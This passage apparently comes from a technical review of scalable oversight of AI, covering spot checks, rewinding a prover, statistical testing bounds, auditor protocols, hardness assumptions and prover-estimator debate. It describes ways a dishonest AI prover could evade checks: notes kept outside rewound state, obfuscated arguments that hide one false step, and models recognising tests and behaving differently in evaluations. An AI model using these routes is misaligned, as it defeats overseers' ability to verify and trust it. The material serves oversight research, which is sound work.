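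Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against random human error, but it doesn't by itself reduce the number of spot checks needed. If 11 people judge each of 1,000 clauses and all agree, a liar has to change six answers out of 11,000, or 0.055%, compared with 0.1% when one person judges each clause. Redundancy makes spot checks more effective only if a false conclusion forces errors across many different questions. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn the idea into a theorem and which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

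### Signed answers

Another way around the barrier is to have the oracle sign its answers. A digital signature lets anyone confirm that an answer came from the oracle, so the prover can't invent one. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) shows that, with signed answers, the verifier doesn't need to query the oracle, even if the outcome depends on every answer. Anyone can check the resulting proof, and the prover can update it after each step of a long interaction without keeping the full history.

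Requiring signed answers works well for a database or a laboratory that can sign its results automatically. With human judgment, the prover can no longer predict what people would say, because it needs their signatures. People then have to answer every question in the computation, which is the work that oversight most needs to avoid. A signature also shows only who answered, not whether the answer was right.

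For unsigned oracles, Goldwasser and Kalai build similar updatable proofs for robust computations, but checking them requires a secret key. The key determines which answers the verifier will check, and a prover who knew this could lie about the others. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that some secrecy or randomness is unavoidable in general. If everyone can predict the checks, no such proof system with short public parameters and few questions works for all robust computations, and none works even for a simple majority of the answers. Updatable proofs also require every intermediate state to be robust, which doesn't follow from the final output being robust.

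Signatures also help when the data behind an answer are confidential. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, give the example of a company that wants to prove that a secret drug candidate passes laboratory tests. A verifier who orders a test has to submit the molecule, so the company would have to reveal it. The paper proves that, without signatures, no protocol can hide the secret for every computation with an oracle, even if the verifier does as much work as the prover. The result also holds for debate. If the laboratory signs its results, the company can prove the claim without revealing the molecule.

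### Restoring a model to an earlier state

Cryptographic fingerprints stop a prover from changing its record after it receives the questions. A verifier who controls the computer running the prover can prevent this more directly. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the verifier saves the model's state and restores it between questions.

Suppose the prover has prepared a long record, and the verifier wants to read entries 7 and 912. The verifier saves the prover's state when the record is complete, asks for entry 7, restores the saved state, and asks for entry 912. Without the restore, a dishonest prover could make up an answer for entry 912 that fits its answer for entry 7. The restored prover has no memory of the earlier question, so its answer for each entry depends only on the saved state and the entry's number. Its answers are therefore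 as fixed as if it had written them all down in advance. The saved state has to include the prover's source of random numbers, since new random numbers could make the answers vary. Cross-examination in debate uses separate copies of a debater for much the same purpose, but this method needs no opponent.

The record contains the oracle's answers and every intermediate result of the computation, encoded with an error-correcting code that spreads each mistake over many entries. The verifier reads a few entries to confirm that the record describes a valid computation with the claimed output. It then picks some of the recorded questions at random and compares the recorded answers with the oracle's.

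For an ε-robust computation, the theorem guarantees that the honest prover always convinces the verifier and that a dishonest one succeeds with probability at most one third, however much computing power it has. Repeating the protocol 26 times lowers this probability to below 2^−40. Up to logarithmic factors, the prover's running time in each run is proportional to the size of the computation. The verifier's running time grows only with the lengths of the input and output and with 1/ε, and it makes about 1/ε oracle queries. The verifier must read the whole description of the computation before the first run, but it can reuse this work for other inputs. The protocol uses no cryptography.

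Guan and colleagues tested the method on the MNIST digits from the 2018 debate experiment. The oracle was a six-pixel classifier like the judge in that experiment. The computation gives the classifier many random sets of six pixels from one image and reports whether most of its answers are a given digit. About 31% of the answers would have to change to reverse the typical result, so 77 checks are enough to bring the chance of missing a lie below 2^−41. The table gives medians over about 50 images, with times as multiples of the time taken to run the computation directly.

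| Questions in the computation | Questions the verifier asks | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 | 117 |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.2 | 61 |
| 67 million (2^26) | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

The number of questions stays between 74 and 80 as the computation grows more than 260,000-fold. The times look worse than they would in real use because the classifier's answers came from a stored table. If a person took a minute to answer each question, the verifier's 76 questions would take just over an hour, and the rest of the running time would be negligible.

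This experiment shows how much work the protocol takes, but not that the protocol is needed. Guan and colleagues note that a verifier could estimate a majority from about as many random samples without any prover. The protocol becomes necessary when later questions depend on earlier answers or when the computation processes the answers further, and their test involves neither. They also chose images for which, in the smallest version of the computation, at least an eighth of the answers would have to change to reverse the majority.

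Guan and colleagues also compared rewinding with cryptography on an ordinary computation without an oracle. They used Flock, a state-of-the-art SNARG that proves someone computed a standard hash function correctly on many inputs. When they kept Flock's underlying proof but replaced the cryptographic fingerprints with rewinding, the prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. On the largest instance, its time fell from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds. Part of the gain comes from a lower security setting, which rewinding allows because the prover gets only one attempt and the verifier observes it. A SNARG prover can retry in private until it gets favourable random challenges.

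### Where rewinding fails

The guarantee fails if the prover can store anything that the verifier doesn't rewind. A model that writes "asked about entry 7" to an outside file could read the note after its state is restored and adapt its next answer. It could also send the note to another model, and it might be able to detect the rewind from a clock. The verifier therefore has to control everything the model can write to or read from. A language model would need a separate program to encode millions of numbers, which makes this harder because the verifier would have to restore that program's memory too.

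Guan and colleagues' theorem also does not count the work of restoring a state. The verifier restores the state before every entry it reads, and a real model's state has to be copied each time.

Rewinding doesn't help with tasks that aren't robust. It stops the prover from changing its answers, but the prover can choose one false answer before the questions begin and repeat it. To find the one bad clause in the contract, the verifier would still have to check nearly every clause.

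All these protocols also assume that the verifier has a description of the computation and lacks only the time to carry it out. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem how to check tasks that people can't describe as a procedure, such as a task that a model has learned but nobody knows how to do.

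## Checking average behaviour instead of every input

People can test a model by running it on sample inputs and judging the outputs, without describing how it should do its task. This estimates how often the model fails but doesn't prove that it never does. Counting a network's bad inputs exactly is harder than verifying it, but estimating their share takes the same number of samples regardless of the network's size. A low failure rate is enough for many purposes. For instance, the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched for debate tolerates a small share of wrong answers. Agarwal writes that all current alignment evaluations work by sampling, including benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures.

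### Three million clean tests

Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs, and testers draw n inputs independently and at random. All n tests come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, a clean run rules out every p for which this probability is below 5%. The limit is where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n. For a failure rate of one in a million, the exact number of tests needed is 2,995,731.

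| Clean tests | Failure rate at most about | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

If one test fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. The limit also depends on judging each output correctly, and it doubles if the grader misses half of all failures. A person who takes a minute per output would need about 25 working years to judge three million.

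The last row of the table shows why it is difficult to rule out severe failures by testing. To show that a model will probably cause no more than one disaster over its whole period of use, testers need three times as many clean tests as there will be uses. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

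They suggest testing risky conversations more often than they occur in normal use, then correcting for the oversampling. If all failures occur in a kind of conversation that makes up one in a thousand, 3,000 clean tests of that kind are enough to bound the overall failure rate at one in a million. But testers have to know which kinds of conversation produce failures, and a new kind of failure may occur in others.

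### The statistical barrier

Agarwal's second impossibility theorem, the statistical barrier, concerns procedures that examine a limited number of inputs. If such a procedure never certifies a misaligned system, it must reject some aligned ones. Unlike the semantic barrier, this would hold even if P equaled NP, because the tester lacks information rather than computing time.

In Agarwal's example, a system receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above a threshold θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05, so that it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only when x is between those two numbers. A tester who tries no input in that range can't tell them apart, and has to reject both if it must never approve a misaligned system. Any n queries leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the limit for alignment is in the middle of that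 gap, the tester wrongly rejects every aligned system whose threshold is in the lower half, a range at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide.

This example overstates the barrier. A tester who knows the limit is 0.05 can try x = 0.05, and that one output settles the question for every θ except 0.05. Agarwal's bound applies only if someone sets the limit after the tester chooses the queries. The proof also assumes that the tester learns about the system only through its outputs. Verification tools read the weights, which lets them cover infinitely many inputs at once.

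The theorem rules out certainty from outputs alone because, whatever inputs are tested, another system could behave the same on all of them and differently elsewhere. Random testing instead accepts a small chance of error. About 3,000 random inputs are enough to tell a failure rate of 4% from one of 6% with an error probability below 1%.

### Letting the model's owner do most of the work

Estimating a rate to within a margin g takes on the order of 1/g² evaluations, or about 10,000 for a margin of one percentage point. Each evaluation means running the model and judging its output. An outside auditor may not have the resources to do this, and has no reason to trust the owner's figures. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a protocol in which the owner makes the 1/g² evaluations and the auditor repeats only about 1/g of them.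 An interactive proof of proximity shows only that a claim is close to the truth.

Suppose the owner claims that 2% of outputs are harmful, but the true rate is 4%. The auditor picks 10,000 random inputs, and the owner judges whether each output is harmful. At least 3% of these outputs will almost certainly be harmful, so to report 2%, the owner must misjudge at least 100 of them. If the auditor rechecks 300 of the outputs at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding a false judgment.

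Couteau and colleagues also shorten the messages by having the owner send only the total number of harmful outputs. The two sides then keep halving the sample, as in the debate over a false count of primes, until one output remains for the auditor to judge. Here each half is chosen at random instead of by an opponent. If the total is wrong by a share g of the sample, each full round of halving catches the error with probability at least g, so the auditor needs about 1/g rounds. The paper proves that no protocol can improve on either number of evaluations by more than a constant factor.

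This reduces the number of evaluations, but not always the amount of data needed. If the inputs come from real users, the auditor still has to collect about 1/g² fresh ones, and interaction doesn't reduce that number unless the rate is close to 0% or 100%. If a program generates synthetic inputs, about 1/g are enough. The parties can also use a public lottery, drawn after the owner has fixed the model, to choose the inputs. The owner then evaluates the model on them once, and any number of auditors can check the result.

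The method covers accuracy, rates of harmful output and several measures of fairness, all of which are averages or comparisons between averages. But it doesn't reduce the number of evaluations needed to check for very rare failures. If the owner claims that there are none, an auditor who wants to rule out a failure rate above one in a million still has to make about three million evaluations, because the owner could have marked the few failures as successes.

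Disagreement between honest graders also limits the protocol. If the owner's and the auditor's graders disagree on 3% of outputs, the protocol works only for margins above 6 percentage points. Certifying a rate of one in a million would require them to disagree on fewer than one output in two million, which is unrealistic for human judgments of harm.

### Two competing provers

With a second prover, the auditor can skip most evaluations. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies how an auditor can choose the better of two models when checking an answer takes a lot of resources. The auditor has help from two provers, at least one of whom is honest. For example, the models might predict how proteins interact, and checking a prediction may mean making the proteins and imaging them under an electron microscope.

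In the simplest version, the learner sends random inputs to both provers, who report what each model outputs and what the right answer is. If the provers agree on everything, the reports are correct, since one prover is honest. If they disagree anywhere, the learner checks one disputed value, finds out who lied, and uses the other prover's reports for the rest. The learner therefore checks at most one value, so the same method would reduce the three million judgments in the previous example to one.

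Random inputs don't help if the models differ on only one input in a trillion. Only the inputs on which they differ matter for the choice, so in a protocol by Canetti and colleagues, the provers supply random samples of those inputs, and the learner can detect a biased selection. When all d-bit inputs are equally likely and each answer is either right or wrong, the learner picks, with high probability, a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one. The learner queries the ground truth only once, and the amount of communication grows polynomially with d and with 1/ε². With one prover, the learner would have to check the ground truth on almost every possible input.

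The work shifts to the provers. Without prior knowledge of the models, they may need exponentially many queries to find the inputs on which the models differ. Reading the weights doesn't solve this in general, because an efficient protocol of this kind could be used to solve 3-SAT. Canetti and colleagues also prove that a learner who knows the input distribution only through samples needs at least 1/η of them to choose correctly to within an error of η. Competition between provers can therefore spare the learner from judging a million inputs, but the learner still has to collect them. If both provers give the same false report, the learner has nothing to check.

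### Certificates that anyone can check

The protocols so far need the prover to be available to answer questions. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) replaces this exchange with a document that a company publishes once, along with its model. Each user can then check the model against data from their own setting, even if the company used different data.

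The method covers learning algorithms that rely on a series of k averages over the data, each estimated to within τ. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, is an example because each step uses the average direction in which the weights should change. Which average is needed next depends on the earlier estimates, and those can reflect quirks of the sample, so an algorithm that keeps reusing the same data may fit the quirks. The best known methods avoid this with about √k/τ² samples.

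The certificate is the list of answers. A user replays the algorithm with those answers, which fixes all k questions before the user's own data are used. The user then checks every answer on one fresh dataset of only about log(k)/τ² samples. For a million questions and an accuracy of τ = 0.01, ignoring constants and smaller factors, the learner needs 10 million samples and the user needs about 140,000.

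If the check succeeds, the model is, with high probability, as valid for the user's data as if the user had run the algorithm on them. If the user's data differ too much from the company's, the check may fail, but the probability that it wrongly approves the model is small. The check saves data but not computing time, because replaying the algorithm takes about as long as running it. For a frontier model, the user would have to repeat the training run. The certificate covers only the goal that the algorithm provably achieves, such as a low average error, and a model can reach that goal and still fail badly in rare cases.

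### Whether the tests resemble real use

A run of tests with no failures bounds the failure rate on inputs like the test inputs. Couteau and colleagues calculate how much this bound weakens if real inputs differ from the test inputs. They use the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the test and real distributions give to any event. The failure rates can differ by at most this distance. So if tests on synthetic inputs bound the rate at one in a million, and the distance is 0.001, the bound for real use is only about one in a thousand.

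The general bound is weaker for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the test data and the distance is 0.01, the group's failure rate could be off by as much as 50 percentage points. The protocols don't measure the distance, and measuring it may require a lot of real data.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to reduce the difference directly. They took real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After the release, the researchers compared the predicted rates with the real ones. Across three releases, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Where a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the method predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases.

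The correlation somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because many rates hardly change from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, using the previous model's rates as the prediction worked about as well overall. The largest error was for a behaviour in which the model used the web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The prediction was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. An error of that size would turn a bound of one in a million into one in 48,000. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and the real software, which OpenAI can probably fix. It is harder to account for the new uses a more capable model may attract, because old conversations don't contain them. Attackers also choose their inputs to cause failures, so a rate measured on ordinary conversations doesn't apply to attacks.

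### Models that recognise tests

If a model can detect even realistic tests, it can pass any number of them and still behave badly in real use. The 3/n bound would still be correct, but only for inputs that look like tests.

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 98.9–100% of records from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It seems to have recognised most of the evaluations by their exam-style questions or by requests for a file with a name such as "solution.py". It labelled replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones.

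Stronger models more often consider whether they are being evaluated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

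A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. If it suspected a test in every conversation, it would have no reason to treat tests differently from real use. But OpenAI writes that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic looked for signs of such awareness inside Mythos 5.2 and linked them to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In cheema's view, Anthropic hardly estimates how, or how much, the awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the measured failure rate for the effect of awareness.

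Replaying real conversations gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested, but ordinary conversations rarely include situations where it could do severe harm, such as an unguarded chance to copy its own weights. Testers have to invent those situations, and a capable model can more easily recognise invented situations as tests.

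## How much weight the hardness assumptions can bear after 2026

Debate, checkable answers and statistical testing are attractive largely because proving how a large network behaves seems infeasible, though nobody has proved that it is. The hardness theorems show that verification is at least as hard as certain other problems, which theorists only assume are hard. In October 2026, one of these assumptions turned out to be false.

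### P ≠ NP and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P ≠ NP, no method solves every 3-SAT formula in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, and even a proof would leave room for methods much faster than the known ones. For example, P ≠ NP does not rule out a method that takes 2^√n steps for n variables. For 900 variables, that method would take about a billion steps, whereas trying every assignment would mean checking about 10^271 of them.

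The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is the conjecture that for some fixed ε above 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(εn) steps. ETH implies P ≠ NP, but it could be false even if P ≠ NP is true.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their AI systems had disproved ETH. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, both algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a formula with a fixed number of alternatives per clause in

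2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

steps. Both companies formalised their proofs in Lean, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the formal statement of OpenAI's theorem and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to disprove ETH.

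Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's two methods with the formula (x or y) and (y or z), which has five satisfying assignments. The clauses share y, so we can't count each one separately and multiply. The method replaces y in the second clause with (1 − T)y + Tz. At T = 0 this is the original formula. At T = 1 the second clause becomes "z or z", and the formula splits into two independent parts with 3 and 1 satisfying assignments, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. Between these points the count follows the line 5 − 2T, so the value 3 and the slope −2 at T = 1 are enough to recover the 5 at T = 0. For large formulas, the algorithm evaluates a more complicated polynomial at points where the formula almost splits into small groups. Computing the polynomial's slope and higher rates of change there takes the most computation, because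 the split holds at those points but not near them.

### A bound just below exponential

The new bound is subexponential because its exponent, divided by n, shrinks towards 0 as n grows, though extremely slowly. The table uses 1 for the unstated constant in the exponent and compares the bound with 2^(n^0.99), which would be a slightly stronger kind of result.

| Variables (n) | New exponent as a share of n | n^0.99 as a share of n |
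|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 71% | 87% |
| 10^100 | 36% | 10% |
| 10^1,000 | 16% | 10^−8 % |
| 10^10,000 | 6.6% | 10^−98 % |

The real constant is larger than 1. Dias and Lima calculate that if it were 3, the bound would be lower than the time needed to try every assignment only for formulas with more than about 10^126 variables.

Translating other problems into 3-SAT can also easily erase the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of graph problems whose solution has to be connected. The natural translation needs about n log n variables for a graph with n points, and with that many variables the new algorithms no longer run in subexponential time in n. Translating a verification question would raise a similar difficulty, because the formula has to encode the network's weighted sums digit by digit.

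### Crossover sizes

An algorithm's crossover size is the input size at which it starts to beat older methods. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated this size for Anthropic's algorithm against the best earlier ones, then lowered it. Szeider calculated a related figure for OpenAI's algorithms, the input size below which they try every assignment.

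| Algorithm | Threshold | Size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, appendix | exhaustive search below | 2^131071 variables and clauses |
| OpenAI, main text | exhaustive search below | 2^(10^10) variables |
| Anthropic, equal numbers of clauses and variables | overtakes older methods at | 2^33858 clauses, or about 2^420 after Majdoddin's changes |
| Anthropic, any 3-SAT formula | overtakes older methods at | about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, or 2^(8.6 × 10^9) after the changes |

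Even the smallest of these numbers, 2^420, is about 10^126, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The disproof therefore doesn't speed up any verification tool. The 3-SAT networks in the 2026 verification competition encode formulas with at most 100 variables, and OpenAI's algorithms would try every possible assignment for these formulas, up to 2^100.

Better engineering won't close this gap, so a practical method would need a new idea. Majdoddin proves that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. OpenAI's algorithm is outside this class, but Majdoddin estimates that even with plausible improvements its crossover would stay near 2^370,000.

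### What verification loses

The reductions are theorems, so the disproof of ETH doesn't affect them. Network verification is still coNP-complete. It is also still W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, meaning a fixed-parameter tractable method for it would give one for Clique, the problem of finding k mutually connected points in a graph.

| Result | Assumption it needs | Status of the assumption |
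|---|---|---|
| No complete tool is always fast on ReLU networks | P ≠ NP | open |
| Having few inputs doesn't make verification fixed-parameter tractable | FPT ≠ W[1] | open |
| Brute force over a network's regions is close to optimal | ETH | false |
| No tool is always fast for certain transformers with unlimited input length | none | – |

The third result needs a new premise. In the version of their paper dated 3 September 2026, less than two months before the announcement, Froese and colleagues called the n^((l−1)d) method "essentially optimal" under ETH. Their argument had two parts. First, ETH implied that finding k connected points among n takes at least n^(ck) steps for some constant c above 0. Second, their reduction turned this problem into a network whose number of inputs, d, is proportional to k, so the exponent for verification had to grow in proportion to d. The second part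 still holds, but the first has lost its justification, and so has their claim that the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of layers.

This doesn't mean that a faster method exists. The reduction translates Clique into verification, so even a much faster algorithm for Clique would not speed up verification. *Counting 6-Cliques in O(n^5.97) time and O(log n) space* (Jabal Ameli, Mohrin and Nederlof, 2026) reports that Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir have lowered the exponent for Clique by a fixed fraction when k is large, using algebra like that in the ETH disproofs. Their exponent is still proportional to k, so the old lower bound may still be true.

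Some other lower bounds based on ETH have already failed. One concerned Cluster Editing, the problem of turning a graph into separate, fully connected groups by adding or deleting at most k lines. Under ETH, no method could solve this in time subexponential in k, but *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives one that does. The method required a new reduction to 3-SAT because older reductions produced formulas that were too large.

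### Replacement assumptions

Brunner and colleagues propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt stated in 1990. It says that no method solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above 0. SH therefore rules out an exponent of L^0.99 but allows L/√(log L), so the new algorithms don't contradict it. Brunner and colleagues prove that for 3-SAT, the hypothesis is equally strong when stated in terms of the number of variables instead of the length.

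They also prove a general rule for recovering lower bounds. If a reduction turns every formula of size s into an instance of size at most about s^b, then under SH no method solves the target problem in 2^(N^(1/b−ε)) steps, where N is the size of the instance. The 3-SAT network described earlier has 2n + m ReLUs for n variables and m clauses, so b is 1. Under SH, therefore, no complete tool can settle every network with N ReLUs in 2^(N^0.99) steps. This is nearly as strong as the corresponding bound under ETH.

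But SH doesn't recover the result about networks with few inputs. Applied to the same construction, the rule implies only that the number of steps can't be 2^(d^0.99) times a polynomial. The assumption that FPT ≠ W[1] already excludes more. If it holds, no method finds k connected points in F(k) × n^c steps, where F is any computable function and c is a constant. For verification, this means that the exponent of n must keep growing with d, but it doesn't determine how fast. Pilipczuk (2017), in *ETH and SETH lower bounds*, noted that this assumption seems too weak to distinguish n^k from n^√k or n^(log k). For a network with 1,000 units in one hidden layer and 64 inputs, these equal 10^192, 10^24 and 10^18.

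*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) shows that this assumption can still recover many exact bounds for other problems, including several on graphs. Network verification is not among these problems, and Brunner and colleagues do not list a bound for it under SH. Molter describes another candidate, the k × k Clique Hypothesis, which Stefan Szeider proposed after ETH fell. It concerns a graph with k² points arranged in a square grid. The hypothesis says that it takes about k^k steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent, to decide whether one can pick a point from each row so that every two chosen points are connected.

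This hypothesis implies that the exponent for Clique grows in proportion to k. Combined with the reduction by Froese and colleagues, it would restore the lower bound for verification. But it is a weaker foundation than ETH seemed to be, because it assumes a bound that theorists previously derived from ETH.

The events of 2026 are a reason for caution about all such premises. ETH had stood for 27 years. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, disproved a similar assumption about generalised graphs in a long chat with one AI model, followed by refinements from another, and credits the result almost entirely to AI. However, these disproofs all concern how large an exponent has to be, and none comes close to solving an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Claims that a particular brute-force method is optimal therefore deserve much less confidence than before, while the case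 for P ≠ NP has changed little.

### Cryptographic assumptions

Hardness is an obstacle for verification tools, but succinct arguments depend on it because their guarantees hold only if a dishonest prover can't solve certain problems. Guan and colleagues question whether oversight should rely on such hardness assumptions while AI increasingly threatens them.

One of these problems is the discrete logarithm on elliptic curves. An elliptic curve has a rule for adding points, so anyone can quickly compute xG, the sum of x copies of a point G. Recovering x from G and xG is much harder. For a 256-bit curve, the standard general method takes about 2^128 steps.

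Some succinct arguments rely on the hardness of finding discrete logarithms to stop the prover from changing a number after committing to it. The prover commits to a number a by publishing aG + rH, where r is random and G and H are fixed points on an elliptic curve. Suppose the prover discovers that H = 5G. Then 3G + 4H and 8G + 3H both equal 23G, so a prover who committed to 3 can later claim that the number was 8, and the verifier would accept either.

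Shortly after the ETH disproofs, researchers in Bochum, including Akshima and Eike Kiltz, posted an algorithm that computes elliptic-curve discrete logarithms on ordinary computers, as kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. Guan and colleagues build on the disproofs to give a subexponential algorithm for the same problem. A 24 November paper, which 菅野 discusses in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, gives a subexponential method that uses no randomness. As with 3-SAT, a subexponential bound alone doesn't show that anyone can break a 256-bit curve.

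Some reports suggest a more practical attack. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency has warned of "recent discoveries" that affect elliptic-curve systems now in use, but not RSA, another widely used system. The agency still accepts an older list of approved algorithms as a stopgap, so the discovery may mainly affect smaller curves. Wang's suggestion that the agency had known of the weakness for years is speculation. On 5 December, Cook's *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (2026) still described reports of an attack on 256-bit curves as rumours.

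Newer systems have also lost some of their safety margin. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack still takes exponential time but roughly halves the scheme's security in bits. At 128 bits, that would reduce the work from 2^128 steps to about 2^64. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack doesn't work against the related scheme Falcon.

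Kilian's succinct argument needs only a secure hash function, so a fast discrete-logarithm algorithm would not break it. But hash functions have not been proved secure either, and in oversight the untrusted prover may be an AI system capable of finding new attacks. Debate, the rewinding protocol and the simplest spot checks avoid this problem because they use no cryptography.

### What would change the picture

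A SAT algorithm that runs in 2^√n steps with small constants would disprove SH. It could also let verification tools translate some networks into formulas and solve them directly, if the formulas stayed small enough. If SH fails, Brunner and colleagues suggest assuming that the exponent is at least some smaller power of the input length. If that fails too, they suggest measuring running times on a finer scale that ends at P = NP.

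If P = NP, every safe ReLU network would have a proof of safety that a computer could find in polynomial time. The search might still be too slow to be useful in practice, since a polynomial running time could be n^100. A fast enough algorithm would also let a prover break the hash functions that succinct arguments rely on.

A proof that P ≠ NP would establish that no complete verification tool is fast on every network, though it wouldn't show that trained networks are among the hard ones. Theorists are far from such a proof. One way to prove it would be to show that some problem in NP needs circuits whose gate count grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. But *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) points out that nobody has yet proved, for any problem in NP, that the gate count must grow even slightly faster than linearly.

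## Whether an honest debater can always afford to win

Verifying large networks will probably stay hard, so it matters a lot whether methods such as debate can replace verification. The 2018 theorem about debate assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, so an honest one can lose because the winning reply takes too much computation to find.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

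In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests in which people debated physics questions before human judges. They found ways to stop several kinds of cheating, such as evasive answers and shifting definitions, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose x is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers up to the square root of x into a thousand ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these thousand statements is false. Bob has run the test, so he knows Alice is wrong, but to identify the false statement he would have to find which range contains a factor. If he picks a range at random, his chance of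 picking the right one is one in a thousand. Alice then splits the chosen range into a thousand smaller ones, and after three rounds his chance is one in a billion. The judge almost always checks a true statement and rules for Alice.

Bob could present the test and a proof that it works. But Alice can answer that his proof must also contain an error that she can't locate. The judge then faces two long arguments, and nearly every step anyone checks in either is correct. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that errors in a short proof are easier to find than factors. In their physics debates, they saw no such difference between the honest and the dishonest arguments.

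They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". The first assertion is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. She defends each assertion in the same way, with a new uncertain statement. After twenty rounds she has 1,048,576 assertions, exactly one of which is false.

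The judge can't reject every argument that might hide a flaw, because honest arguments can be just as long and delicate. In the honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, overseers can trust debate only for problems in MA, the version of NP whose verifier can toss coins. MA is probably much smaller than PSPACE. Experts can be rightly confident of many things they can't prove to a layperson step by step.

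The doubly-efficient protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids obfuscation by assuming that Alice can write out her whole argument in steps people could check. Bob can then find any false step by repeating the work.

### Estimating instead of refuting

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) announced a protocol in which Bob only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw. The current version, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), works as follows.

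1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, about right or too high, and splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether it makes the original claim true.
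5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. At the last level, a person judges the sub-claim that remains.

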